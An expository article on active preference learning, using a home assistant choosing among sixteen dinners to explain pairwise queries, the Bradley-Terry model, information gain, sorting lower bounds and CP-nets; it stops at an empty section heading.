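# Learning what people and societies prefer by asking them, and how background knowledge reduces the questions needed

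## What it means to learn preferences by asking

Preference learning is the task of working out, from evidence about a person, which outcomes that person prefers. One way to get this evidence is to ask. A program that recommends films, plans a robot's movements or drafts text for someone needs an estimate of what that person wants, but people can seldom describe their preferences completely. Few could put a number on every possible outcome, though most can say which of two they would rather have. Answering questions takes time and patience, so much of the research is about how to learn preferences with fewer questions.

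### Terms, and sixteen dinners

A world state is one complete way things could turn out, but only a small part of the world matters for most decisions. For example, a home assistant choosing dinner for one resident might consider only whether the meal contains meat, is spicy, is served hot, and takes long to prepare. The properties we use to describe world states are called features. Four yes/no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 dinners, and each is a world state for the assistant's purposes.

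A preference is the resident's ranking of one world state above another, such as a hot curry above a cold ham salad. A utility function gives every world state a number, with higher numbers for more preferred states. Suppose that heat is worth 2 to the resident, spice 2, a long preparation −1 and meat 0. A quick, hot, spicy dinner then scores 4, and a slow, cold, mild one scores −1. Researchers call the function a reward function when its numbers guide a machine's actions. This arithmetic is common in robotics. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) scores a trajectory, meaning a robot's path over time, by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. The robot can compute the features but has to learn the weights.

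A query is a question that the learner puts to the person. Much of the literature uses pairwise comparisons, which ask which of two options is better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards, describes them as a low-effort channel, but answers that take little effort also give the machine little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that one comparison yields at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on preference learning, lists alternatives that let people express more, including remarks in ordinary language and partial rankings.

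### Data at hand and questions of one's own choosing

In passive learning, the learner works from whatever data it receives. The assistant might have a log of last year's dinners and what the resident thought of each. If the previous cook never used chilli, the log won't show whether the resident likes it, however many entries it has. In active learning, the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the assistant can ask about chilli directly.

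*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) compares training a program on randomly chosen examples with letting it choose which examples to have labeled. In one test, the task was to learn which of two overlapping groups each of 400 artificial points belonged to. After 30 labels, the program classified 70% of the remaining points correctly if the labeled points were random, and 90% if it had chosen them itself. Most of the random points lay far from the border between the groups, where the label was easy to predict anyway, while the program mostly chose points near the border. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on real text, 81% against 73%, when the task was to sort messages about baseball from messages about hockey. These labels were categories, not preferences, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting how many questions it would save when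 asking someone what they want for dinner.

Choosing questions has drawbacks. Each query depends on the answers to all the previous ones, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* notes, so the learner cannot write all its questions in advance. A learner that composes its own queries may also produce meaningless ones. Settles recounts an early experiment in which a program asked people to identify handwritten characters it had generated, and many of the images were hybrids that resembled no character.

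### The loop

In active preference learning, the learner keeps a set of possible preferences, or a probability for each. It chooses a query, receives the answer, and updates the set or the probabilities. It then either chooses another query or stops.

The simplest version assumes that people always answer correctly. There are about 21 trillion ways to rank 16 dinners without ties. The assistant starts with all of them, and the first comparison removes exactly half, whichever two dinners it concerns. Computer scientists call the set of hypotheses (here, rankings) that still fit every answer the version space. If the resident ranks curry above stew and stew above salad, the assistant doesn't need to ask about curry and salad, because every remaining ranking has curry above salad.

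When to stop asking depends on what the answers are for. The assistant has to serve a good dinner, and it can do that without knowing which dinner the resident ranks thirteenth and which fourteenth. Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats questioning as a sequence of decisions in which the learner weighs the effort of another question against how much it would improve the final choice. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) defines success as learning, in a small number of queries, a reward function that matches the true one under a chosen measure.

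### Noisy answers

People misread questions, change their minds and toss mental coins between options they like about equally. A learner that strikes out every ranking that conflicts with an answer can therefore lose the true one to a single slip. The usual remedy is to keep probabilities and to assume that a person errs more often when the options are close. The Bradley-Terry model gives this assumption a formula. For options A and B with utilities u(A) and u(B),

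P(the person chooses A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(u(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the utilities. When the utilities are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability rises to 0.73. It is 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.95 for a difference of 3.

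Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the playing strength of competitors and its formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. They also describe two limits. The model uses only differences in utility, so adding 100 to the utility of every dinner changes no prediction, and no number of answers can fix the zero point. It also requires one consistent order underneath the noise, so no utility function can reproduce the preferences of a resident who usually picks curry over stew, stew over salad and salad over curry. *Asking Smarter Questions* addresses the standard model's failure to account for attention. A person comparing two robot movements may look only at speed and ignore how close the arm came to a cup. The robot in that paper therefore sets a parameter before each query to encode which features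 the person is assumed to attend to.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the assistant has reliable figures for heat (worth 2) and meat (worth 0) but is unsure about spice. It considers two hypotheses: the resident likes spice, which adds 2 to a dinner's utility, or dislikes it, which subtracts 2. Most of the neighbours like spicy food, so the assistant's starting probabilities, called a prior, are 0.7 for "likes" and 0.3 for "dislikes". It then asks whether the resident would prefer a spicy lentil soup or an otherwise identical mild one.

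The Bradley-Terry probability of the answer "spicy" is 0.88 under "likes" and 0.12 under "dislikes". Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observed answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the resident says "spicy", the products are 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.617 and 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036, and the probability of "likes" rises to 0.617 / 0.653, or about 0.95. If the resident says "mild", it falls to 0.24, and a later answer of "spicy" to the same kind of question would bring it back to 0.7. The same update can be repeated for each new answer if tastes don't change between questions and if, for a given utility function, one answer doesn't influence the next.

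### What a question is worth

The assistant can calculate the value of a query before asking it. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is zero or one. At the prior of 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 bits. The answer "spicy" would reduce it to 0.31, and "mild" would reduce it to 0.80. The assistant expects "spicy" with probability 0.65 and "mild" with probability 0.35, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.65 × 0.31 + 0.35 × 0.80, or about 0.48. The query's information gain is the difference between 0.88 and 0.48, or 0.40 bits.

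A second calculation gives the same number. It takes the learner's uncertainty about the answer (here 0.93 bits) and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the person's true utilities (0.53 bits). The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use this calculation to explain what makes a good question. A good question is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give clearly. The table applies the calculation to four questions about dinners, with the spice hypotheses at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

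| Query | Chance of the first option if the resident likes spice | Chance if the resident dislikes spice | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy or mild, otherwise alike | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Spicy and cold, or mild and hot | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Hot or cold, otherwise alike | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| With meat or without, otherwise alike | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The meat question shows why "ask whatever you are least sure about" is an unreliable rule. Both hypotheses predict a 50% chance of each answer, so hearing the answer doesn't help tell which hypothesis is right. Questions with near-even odds are most informative only when the hypotheses make different predictions about the answer.

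Other measures can go wrong in this way. Volume removal, an earlier method, favours queries for which either answer would rule out a large share of the possible weights. If the two options are identical, each answer has probability one half under every hypothesis, so the measure counts the query as removing half the possibilities. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* reports that the method can end up comparing a trajectory with itself. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared volume removal with information gain on robot tasks. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning. People also found its questions easier.

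### Three kinds of background knowledge

Background knowledge is everything a learner assumes about preferences before it asks a particular person anything. The 0.7 in the spice example was background knowledge, and so was the assumption that each feature adds a fixed amount to a dinner's utility.

Describing options by their features can greatly reduce the number of values a learner must estimate. Sixteen dinners form 120 pairs, and a learner that assumed nothing would need a separate choice probability for each. Fang and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model replaces these n(n − 1)/2 free numbers with n − 1, or 15 for 16 dinners. If utility is also a weighted sum of four features, the learner needs only four weights. A weaker assumption that still helps is a ceteris paribus preference, which holds when all other features are equal. For example, a ceteris paribus preference for spicy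 over mild settles the eight pairs of dinners that differ only in spiciness. If the resident wants spice only in food served hot, a conditional preference network (CP-net) can record that in a diagram showing which feature preferences depend on other features.

Relations between world states are facts about the world and don't depend on anyone's preferences. Suppose every slow-cooked dinner in this kitchen is a stew or a roast and is hot. Then "slow implies hot" is an implication, meaning that every world state with the first feature also has the second. It rules out four of the 16 dinners, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about them. When a resident requests something slow-cooked, the assistant also doesn't need to ask whether it should be hot.

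A convention is a way of acting or speaking that people in a group follow and expect each other to follow. If everyone in the resident's town eats meatless dinners on Fridays, and the resident asks for "the usual Friday thing", the assistant can rule out eight dinners without asking about meat. Conventions need more caution than implications, because the resident may follow the custom out of politeness but prefer to eat meat.

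### Where the question comes from, and what could answer it

Economists and psychologists studied how people choose between options long before those choices were used to train machines. Stanford's *Human Preference Models* cites the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published on choice behaviour in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden, who used choice models to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system before it opened. Decision-support researchers later tried to elicit individual users' utilities through a computer. Chen and Pu's *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods* (2004) explains that this is hard because users begin with incomplete preferences and have cognitive and emotional limits. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, adopted these tools. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward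 model learns to predict their choices, and training steers the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers its use in language models, image generation, games and robotics, and lists active learning as one way to reduce the number of queries. It remains an open question when the true reward function is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, and how much data a good approximation takes. The UK AI Security Institute raises both questions in a research agenda that includes AISI's *Learning Theory*.

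Evidence on these questions comes from proofs, simulations, experiments with people, and field use. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions in every case they cover, but it cannot show that people satisfy them. In a simulation, a program answers in place of a person, and because the researchers wrote its utility function, they can measure exactly how far the learner's estimate is from the truth. However, the program usually makes the kind of errors that the learner's model assumes. People's errors may not fit the model, but researchers don't know people's true utility functions, so they cannot measure the learner's accuracy exactly. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* used both simulations and experiments with people. Its simulations used randomly generated reward functions, and its participants chose between two movements, each optimised for the weights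 that one of the rival methods had learned. Field use involves real stakes and people who did not volunteer for a study, but a city that sets one budget with one procedure rarely has a second budget to compare it with.

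## What is proved about the number of questions and relations between world states

Proofs about the number of questions usually begin by counting the possible rankings. Each answer gives the assistant only limited information about which ranking is the right one, so every method needs at least a certain number of questions. Relations between world states lower this minimum by ruling out some rankings before the first question. The simplest proofs assume that the resident has a ranking with no ties and always answers according to it.

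### Ranking with no background knowledge

The 16 dinners can be ranked in 16 × 15 × … × 1 ways, written 16!, which is about 21 trillion. Each comparison divides the remaining rankings into two groups, and in the worst case the answer leaves the larger group, which contains at least half of them. Getting from 21 trillion rankings to one therefore takes at least log₂(16!) ≈ 44.25 questions, so the assistant needs at least 45. For n world states, the bound is log₂(n!), rounded up.

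The counting bound is close to the number of comparisons needed, and it is exact for 11 items or fewer. In *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, Stober and Weiß (2022) used an exhaustive computer search to prove that sorting 16 items takes 46 comparisons in the worst case. This disproved the computer scientist Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 would be enough.

Finding only the favourite takes 15 questions. To rule out the other 15 dinners, the assistant must see each one lose at least one comparison. Each comparison has one loser, so the assistant needs at least 15 questions. Fifteen are enough if it keeps comparing the current winner with the next dinner on the list.

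Even a full ranking takes far fewer questions than the 120 pairs of dinners, because preferences are transitive. Transitivity let the assistant skip the question about curry and salad once it knew that stew ranked between them. Suppose the assistant has ranked 15 dinners and must place a lentil soup. It first compares the soup with the eighth dinner. If the resident prefers the soup, the soup also ranks above the seven dinners below the eighth, and the assistant next compares it with the fourth. Four questions place the soup and settle all 15 pairs that contain it. Ranking all 16 dinners this way takes at most 49 questions.

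Sometimes no comparison splits the remaining rankings in half. If the assistant knows only that curry beats stew, and salad is new, three rankings remain, with salad at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Comparing salad with either dish leaves one ranking after one answer and two after the other. The 1/3–2/3 conjecture, which dates from 1968, is that until the ranking is complete, some comparison always leaves at most two thirds of the remaining rankings, whatever the answer. It is still open in general. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (Aires, Chan and colleagues, 2026) made the first general progress on it in over 30 years. It proved that some comparison always splits the rankings slightly more evenly than 27.6% to 72.4%, a tiny improvement on the previous bound. The census in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen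 Elements* (2026) covers up to 14 items, two fewer than the full list of dinners.

Even the weaker figure is useful for an assistant. If every well-chosen question leaves at most 72.4% of the rankings, the number of questions never exceeds the counting bound by much more than a factor of 2.14, so the counting bound is a fair guide to how many questions background knowledge saves.

### Impossible dinners and known orderings

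Some dinners may not exist. Suppose this kitchen serves meat only in roasts and stews, so every meat dinner is hot and takes long to prepare. The assistant can learn these two implications from the cook without asking the resident anything. "Meat implies hot" removes the four cold meat dinners, and "meat implies slow" removes two more, which leaves ten.

Other relations order the remaining dinners. One dinner dominates another if the assistant can tell from what it already knows that the resident prefers the first. For example, if the resident has a ceteris paribus preference for spicy over mild food, a spicy dinner dominates a mild one that is otherwise identical. The table adds two implications and then three ceteris paribus preferences, one at a time.

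| What the assistant knows (each row adds to the previous one) | Dinners | Possible rankings | Minimum questions for a full ranking, by counting | Questions to find the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 21 trillion | 45 | 15 |
| Meat dinners are hot | 12 | 479 million | 29 | 11 |
| Meat dinners are slow | 10 | 3,628,800 | 22 | 9 |
| Spicy beats mild, other things equal | 10 | 113,400 | 17 | 4 |
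| Hot beats cold, other things equal | 10 | 12,600 | 14 | 2 |
| Quick beats slow, other things equal | 10 | 2,160 | 12 | 1 |

The implications remove six of the 16 dinners, a little over a third, but halve the number of questions. Each removed dinner saves the three or four questions needed to place it. The counting bound is exact for ten items, so 22 questions are enough for the ten remaining dinners.

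The preference for spice settles five pairs, none of which follows from the others, so it saves five questions. The preference for heat saves only about three. It settles nothing about meat dinners, because the kitchen has no cold ones, and what it settles about the other dinners partly overlaps with the preference for spice.

Dominance helps most when the assistant only needs the favourite. By the last row, only two dinners have nothing ranked above them: the quick, hot, spicy dinner without meat, and the slow, hot, spicy one with meat. One question decides between them. The full ranking still takes at least 12 questions, because the assistant knows the direction of the resident's preference on three features but not how much of one feature the resident would give up for another.

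Computer scientists study this problem as sorting under partial information. *The Quicksort algorithm and related topics* (2015) gives the lower bound used in the table, log₂ of the number of rankings that fit the known orderings, and an upper bound that is 2n questions higher for n items. For ten dinners, the upper bound is useless because it adds 20 questions, and 22 are enough to rank the dinners without any known orderings. It becomes informative for long lists. According to *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (2024), Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved in 1984 that a constant multiple of the lower bound is enough, however much the learner knows at the start.

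Proving that a good question exists is easier than finding it quickly. A computer can check every ranking of ten dinners and pick the comparison that splits the rankings most evenly, but this is infeasible for a catalogue of thousands. According to *Sorting under Partial Information (without the Ellipsoid Algorithm)* (2009), an algorithm by Kahn and Kim was originally guaranteed to need at most 54.45 times the lower bound on the number of questions.

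### Similar dinners on a map

Someone who loves one curry will probably like a similar one. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, used this idea to prove a theorem about the number of questions needed. They assume that the learner has a map of the items, in which each item is a point in d-dimensional space and similar items are close together. The person is also a point on the map, at a position the learner doesn't know, and prefers items closer to that point. The weighted sums of features that robotics researchers use are a special case of this model.

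On a flat map, the line midway between curry and stew, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the points closer to curry from those closer to stew. Residents prefer the closer dish, so a resident's answer to "curry or stew?" reveals which side they are on. In three dimensions the dividing line becomes a plane, and in higher dimensions a hyperplane.

The dividing lines for all pairs cut the map into cells. People in the same cell are on the same side of every line and so have the same ranking, which means the number of cells equals the number of possible rankings. Each new item adds a dividing line between itself and every earlier item, and each stretch of a new line between crossings cuts one cell in two. Let R(n, d) be the number of possible rankings of n items in d dimensions. If the items are not specially aligned, R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × R(n − 1, d − 1), where the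 first term counts the cells that existed before the last item was added and the second counts the cells it adds. When n = 1 or d = 0, there is only one ranking, so R(n, d) = 1.

Four dinners on a flat map have 18 possible rankings instead of 24. For 16 dinners, the map reduces the number of rankings from 21 trillion to 6,701, and the counting bound from 45 questions to 13. For 32 dinners, the bound is 17 questions with the map and 118 without it. In general, the number of rankings of n dinners on a map with d dimensions grows like n²ᵈ, so the minimum number of questions grows like 2d log₂ n.

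Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes within a constant factor of this minimum on average. It puts the items in random order and adds them one at a time. For each new item, it goes through the earlier items and checks whether the line dividing the two passes through the cell that must contain the person. The person needs to compare the two items only if it does, because otherwise the earlier answers already determine this one.

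The proof bounds the chance that a new dividing line crosses the person's cell. With k items on a flat map, the number of cells grows like k⁴, but a new line crosses only about k² of them. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that the line crosses the person's cell is therefore at most a constant times 1/k². The next item brings k possible comparisons, and each needs a question only if its line crosses that cell, so the expected number of questions about the item is at most a constant times 1/k. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like the logarithm of n, the expected total for n items is at most a constant times log₂ n. In d dimensions, it is at most a constant times d log₂ n.

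Questions picked at random do much worse. Each cell has at least d dividing lines on its boundary, and the learner must ask about all of them to rule out the neighboring cells. A random selection is unlikely to include all those pairs unless it includes nearly every pair. For 16 dinners on a flat map, 85 random questions of the 120 possible give at most an even chance of determining the ranking, and a 90% chance requires at least 114.

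The guarantee is for the average number of questions over possible rankings. Even on a two-dimensional map, items can lie so that one cell has n − 1 sides, and a person in that cell might have to answer n − 1 questions. If some rankings are more common than others, but none is more than c times as likely as it would be if all were equally likely, the average rises by at most a factor of c. In simulations with 100 items, error-free answers and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the counting bound.

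### Adding comparisons to "did you like it?"

Sometimes the learner doesn't need a ranking. A service that suggests restaurants may only need to know which ones a customer would like, so it can simply ask "did you like this one?". In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the learner can also ask "which of these two did you like more?". They assume that a person likes an item when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold.

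With one feature, like/dislike questions are enough. If the resident likes every dinner with more than a certain amount of chilli, the assistant can find the threshold by repeatedly asking about a dinner in the middle of the remaining range. With two features, such as chilli and cooking time, the border between liked and disliked dinners is a line, and this halving method no longer works. If the dinners lie around a circle, the line might separate any one of them from the rest, so the assistant may have to ask about almost every dinner.

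Comparisons solve the problem in two dimensions. The algorithm picks 30 dinners at random, asks whether the person likes each one, and uses up to 30 comparisons to find the liked dinner and the disliked dinner closest to the border. Call the liked one q, and let p and r be its neighbours on the outline that encloses all the liked dinners in the sample. The person likes p and r at least as much as q, so moving from q towards p or r never makes a dinner worse. The person must therefore also like every dinner that can be reached from q by combining those two moves. The same argument applies to the disliked dinners. Each round of at most 60 questions has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining dinners, so the total number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of dinners.

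Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension, which determines when this kind of reduction in questions is possible. It is the smallest k such that any k items include at least one whose like/dislike answer follows from answers about the others. The dimension is 3 for a threshold on one feature and 5 for a line on a flat map. If k is finite, the learner can determine the like/dislike answers for n items with a number of questions proportional to k log k log n. If no such k exists, some collections of n items require a number of questions proportional to n, even with comparisons.

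With N yes/no features, there are 2ᴺ possible items, and in the worst case someone using only like/dislike questions would have to ask about every one. Adding comparisons reduces the number of questions needed to at most a constant times N² log² N. Doubling the number of features then squares the number of items but multiplies this bound by only a little more than four. The theorem does not limit computing time. A direct implementation has to check every unsettled item after each round, and Kane and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists.

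In three or more dimensions, the result also requires either that each item has a short description, such as a set of yes/no features, or that no item lies too close to the border between liked and disliked. Without either condition, the items can be arranged so that a person who dislikes everything and a person who likes exactly one item give the same answers to every question that leaves that item out. The learner then has to ask about each item in turn. Even if every item is far enough from the border, the number of dimensions must still be limited, because if it grows with the number of items, the number of questions can again grow in proportion to n.

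*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) replaces these conditions with an assumption about how the items are spread, and allows the learner a small error rate. It also separates the benefit of comparisons from that of choosing questions, using items spread evenly through a ball as an example. If the learner can use comparisons but can't choose what to ask about, each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies the minimum number of examples by ten. If it can choose but has only like/dislike questions, the minimum grows about 6.3-fold in nine dimensions and closer to tenfold in higher ones. If it can choose its questions and use comparisons, each tenfold cut adds a roughly fixed number of questions, proportional to the number of dimensions.

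### Wrong answers

All of these savings come from drawing conclusions from earlier answers, so one wrong answer can produce many wrong conclusions. The algorithm of Kane and colleagues is especially vulnerable to wrong answers, because it looks for the dinners closest to the border and must ask the person to compare dinners that the person likes about equally. They mention this problem and leave it for future work.

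Jamieson and Nowak treat two kinds of error. If a person answers afresh each time the learner asks, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. For an error rate of p, the number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)², so going from one wrong answer in ten to four in ten multiplies it by 16. But a single resident who has just said "stew" will probably say "stew" again, right or wrong. For these persistent errors, the algorithm compares the two dinners with others that may rank between them. If the resident puts curry above soup and soup above stew, that counts as a vote for curry over stew. When too few dinners can serve as go-betweens, the algorithm skips the item. No method can guarantee the exact ranking under persistent errors, but Jamieson and Nowak prove that a number of questions growing like d log² n gives an approximately correct one with a constant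 probability, which repeated runs in different orders can raise.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, account for errors in people's answers when choosing questions. They use the same kind of map, but a person's answer becomes less reliable as the two items approach equal distance from the person's point. The learner keeps a probability for every position on the map and looks for questions with high information gain. They also prove a lower limit on the error of any method. Halving that limit takes d more questions on a map with d dimensions, which is two on a flat map and ten in ten dimensions, so having fewer dimensions helps even when the learner chooses its questions well.

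*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies which comparisons a learner should ask for, with an application to training language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the learner has to predict the preferred response in every pair. For each pair, the learner has a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true difference in utility between the two responses. Many methods ask about the pair with the widest interval. Zhao and Jun argue that the learner should instead ask about pairs where the sign of the difference, and therefore which response is better, is still uncertain.

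Suppose the interval for curry minus salad runs from 0.5 to 4.5, and the interval for stew minus soup runs from −0.6 to 0.8. The first is almost three times as wide, but all of it is above zero, so the resident almost certainly prefers curry to salad. The second includes zero, so the assistant can't yet tell whether the resident prefers stew or soup. Zhao and Jun's rule calculates how far each interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. That distance is 0.6 for stew and soup, while curry and salad need no further questions.

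They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs in which the utilities differ by 1, except for one pair in which they differ by a small amount ε. Distinguishing that difference from zero takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. The widest-interval rule keeps all the intervals about equally wide, so it asks about every pair as often as is necessary for the hardest one, and the total grows like d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about the easy pairs once their signs are determined, so its total grows like d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 2,000 and 120, though the theorem leaves out constants and logarithms. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm uses the same principle, asking only when both answers are still possible.

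Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, give a reason to be careful with close pairs. They hold that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or so different that they have little in common to compare. In their model, which also places people and options on a map, errors are more likely the farther both options are from the person. For example, suppose one pair of options lies at distances 1 and 2 from the resident, and another at 10 and 11. A standard model based on squared distances predicts a more reliable answer for the second pair, because the squares differ by 21 instead of 3. In the model of Nadagouda and colleagues, if the noise level gives the first pair a 95% chance of a correct answer, the second pair has a 63% chance.

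Info-Synth composes new options instead of choosing them from a list. It places two options on opposite sides of its current estimate of the person's position, a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which the estimate is least certain. In one dimension, the answer is most reliable when each option is as far from the estimate as the person's true position is. The options should therefore move closer together as the estimate improves.

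This work assumes that people answer best at a middle distance and doesn't measure whether they do. The tests used artificial data, one randomly selected user's recorded preferences between text summaries, and a simulated robot. On the artificial data, Info-Synth clearly beat an earlier synthesis method at the higher noise level but barely beat it at the lower one. The earlier method was not designed for this model of answers.

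The two 2026 papers disagree less than they seem to. In Zhao and Jun's model, too, answers about near-ties are close to coin tosses, which is where the 1/ε² comes from. The pairs in their example are unrelated, so the only way to learn about the close pair is to keep asking about it. When the options are connected by features, asking about a different pair may also work. An assistant that doesn't know whether the resident likes chilli could ask them to choose between a mild soup and a noticeably hot one, then infer whether they would prefer the mild soup or one with just a pinch of chilli. This works if the effect of chilli on their preference is proportional to the amount, but not if they like a little and hate a lot.

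The number of questions needed also depends on their purpose. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, because a reward model has to distinguish between good responses as well as find the best. An assistant choosing tonight's dinner loses almost nothing by guessing between two dishes the resident likes about equally. The theorem also assumes that each answer is independent, which is more plausible for a pool of paid labellers than for a single resident asked the same question a hundred times.

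### False relations

A false implication removes options permanently. Suppose the cook can make a cold beef salad, and it is the resident's favourite. An assistant that believes "meat implies hot" will never ask about it or serve it. Even correct answers to every question about the other ten dinners would not reveal the mistake.

A false ordering also makes conclusions about other dinners unreliable. Suppose the resident likes spice in hot food but not in cold food, while the assistant assumes that the resident always prefers spicy food to mild. The resident says that stew is better than spicy cold noodles. Because the assistant ranks the spicy noodles above the mild ones, it concludes that the resident also prefers stew to the mild noodles. The resident may well prefer the mild noodles, but the assistant doesn't ask.

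Efficient questioning makes such mistakes hard to notice. A learner that asks only when both answers fit its assumptions can never receive an answer that contradicts them, so it ends with a complete ranking that agrees with every answer even if the assumptions are wrong. This can happen with Jamieson and Nowak's error-free algorithm when its map is inaccurate. Zhao and Jun's guarantee also assumes that their model of preferences is true. If it isn't, an interval can lie entirely on the wrong side of zero, and their rule then stops asking about that pair.

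Jamieson and Nowak tested their error-tolerant algorithm on data that fit a map only roughly. People had judged how similar 100 sounds were to one another, and the task was to rank the sounds by their similarity to a given one. A two-dimensional map built from all the judgments ordered 23% of pairs differently from how people did. The algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of pairs wrong. Most of its errors therefore came from the map or the judgments themselves, and better questions could have removed only the rest. With a third dimension, the two error rates fell to 21% and 29%, and the algorithm used 18.5% of the comparisons.

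A learner can look for false relations by asking a few questions about pairs it believes it has settled. If the map is wrong about 23% of pairs, ten randomly chosen checks would all match it only about 7% of the time. The learner can also treat a relation as probable instead of certain. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.95 to the resident liking spice, with the same two hypotheses as before, worth plus or minus 2 in utility. Two answers in favour of the mild dish would lower that probability to 0.26, whereas no number of answers would change a starting probability of 1.

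## What is proved about preferences built from features

Whether a preference for spicy soup carries over to spicy noodles depends on how a person's preferences about different features combine. Stronger assumptions about how they combine let the assistant infer more from each answer, but hold for fewer people. The main assumptions, roughly from weakest to strongest, are conditional preferences, generalised additive utilities, additive utilities and lexicographic orders.

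### Four questions, when no feature depends on another

Suppose the resident's preference on each feature is the same regardless of the other features. The assistant describes a quick, cold, mild dinner without meat, then changes one feature at a time, asking whether the resident would prefer it hot, spicy, with meat or slow-cooked. If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the best of the 16 dinners is the quick, hot, spicy one without meat. Four questions is the minimum, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight dinners. Without the assumption, finding the best dinner took 15 questions.

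The answers also settle 65 of the 120 pairs of dinners, those in which one dinner is at least as good as the other on every feature. The other 55 pairs involve a trade-off, such as a hot mild dinner against a cold spicy one, and separate preferences for each feature can't settle them (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, *CP-nets*, 2011).

### When spice depends on heat

Now suppose the resident likes spice in hot food but not in cold. The same four questions give the wrong dinner. The starting dinner is cold, so the resident prefers it mild, and the assistant combines "hot" with "mild". If the assistant knows that the preference for spice depends on heat, it can ask about heat first and then about spice in a hot dinner. Four questions are again enough to find the favourite.

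A CP-net records this kind of dependence. For each feature, the person names its parents, the other features that affect which value they prefer. A table gives the preferred value for each combination of the parents' values, other things being equal. Here an arrow runs from heat to spice, and the table for spice has two rows, "if hot, spicy" and "if cold, mild". Filling in the CP-net takes five questions, one for each row of the four tables. To find the best dinner, the assistant starts with the features that have no parents and follows the arrows, choosing the preferred value of each feature. If the oven breaks, it sets heat to "cold", reads the other row for spice and serves something mild.

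The dependence also settles a trade-off that was open before. Hot mild food beats cold mild food, because the two differ only in temperature. The full order, from best to worst, is therefore hot and spicy, hot and mild, cold and mild, cold and spicy. Boutilier and colleagues find the same pattern in a CP-net for soup and wine. They call it somewhat surprising that getting a parent feature wrong is worse than getting its child wrong, even though nobody stated that priority. With this dependence, five answers settle 74 of the 120 pairs.

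CP-nets usually have no cycles, which guarantees that at least one ranking fits them. This excludes the preferences of a resident who prefers hot food if it is spicy and cold food if it is mild, and who also wants spice only in hot food. These preferences are coherent, but they form a cycle because the preference about heat depends on spice and the preference about spice depends on heat. One remedy is to treat the pair as a single feature with four values. Other cycles are incoherent. If the resident wanted hot food when it was spicy and cold food when it was mild, but mild food when it was hot and spicy food when it was cold, every dinner could be improved by changing one feature, and repeated improvements would lead back to the original dinner.

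Indifference can also make preferences inconsistent. A resident might claim not to care, other things being equal, whether food is hot or cold, but want hot food spicy and cold food mild. No ranking fits these preferences, because hot spicy food beats hot mild food, which ties with cold mild food, which beats cold spicy food, which ties with hot spicy food.

A CP-net's tables compare values of one feature at a time. *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories* (Sachdev, 2007) studies more general rules, such as "hot and mild is better than cold and spicy, other things being equal". Researchers in formal concept analysis, a method of organising objects by their shared features, also use such rules. The number of comparisons Sachdev's algorithm needs to learn a set of these rules exactly can grow exponentially with the number of features.

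### Putting numbers on features

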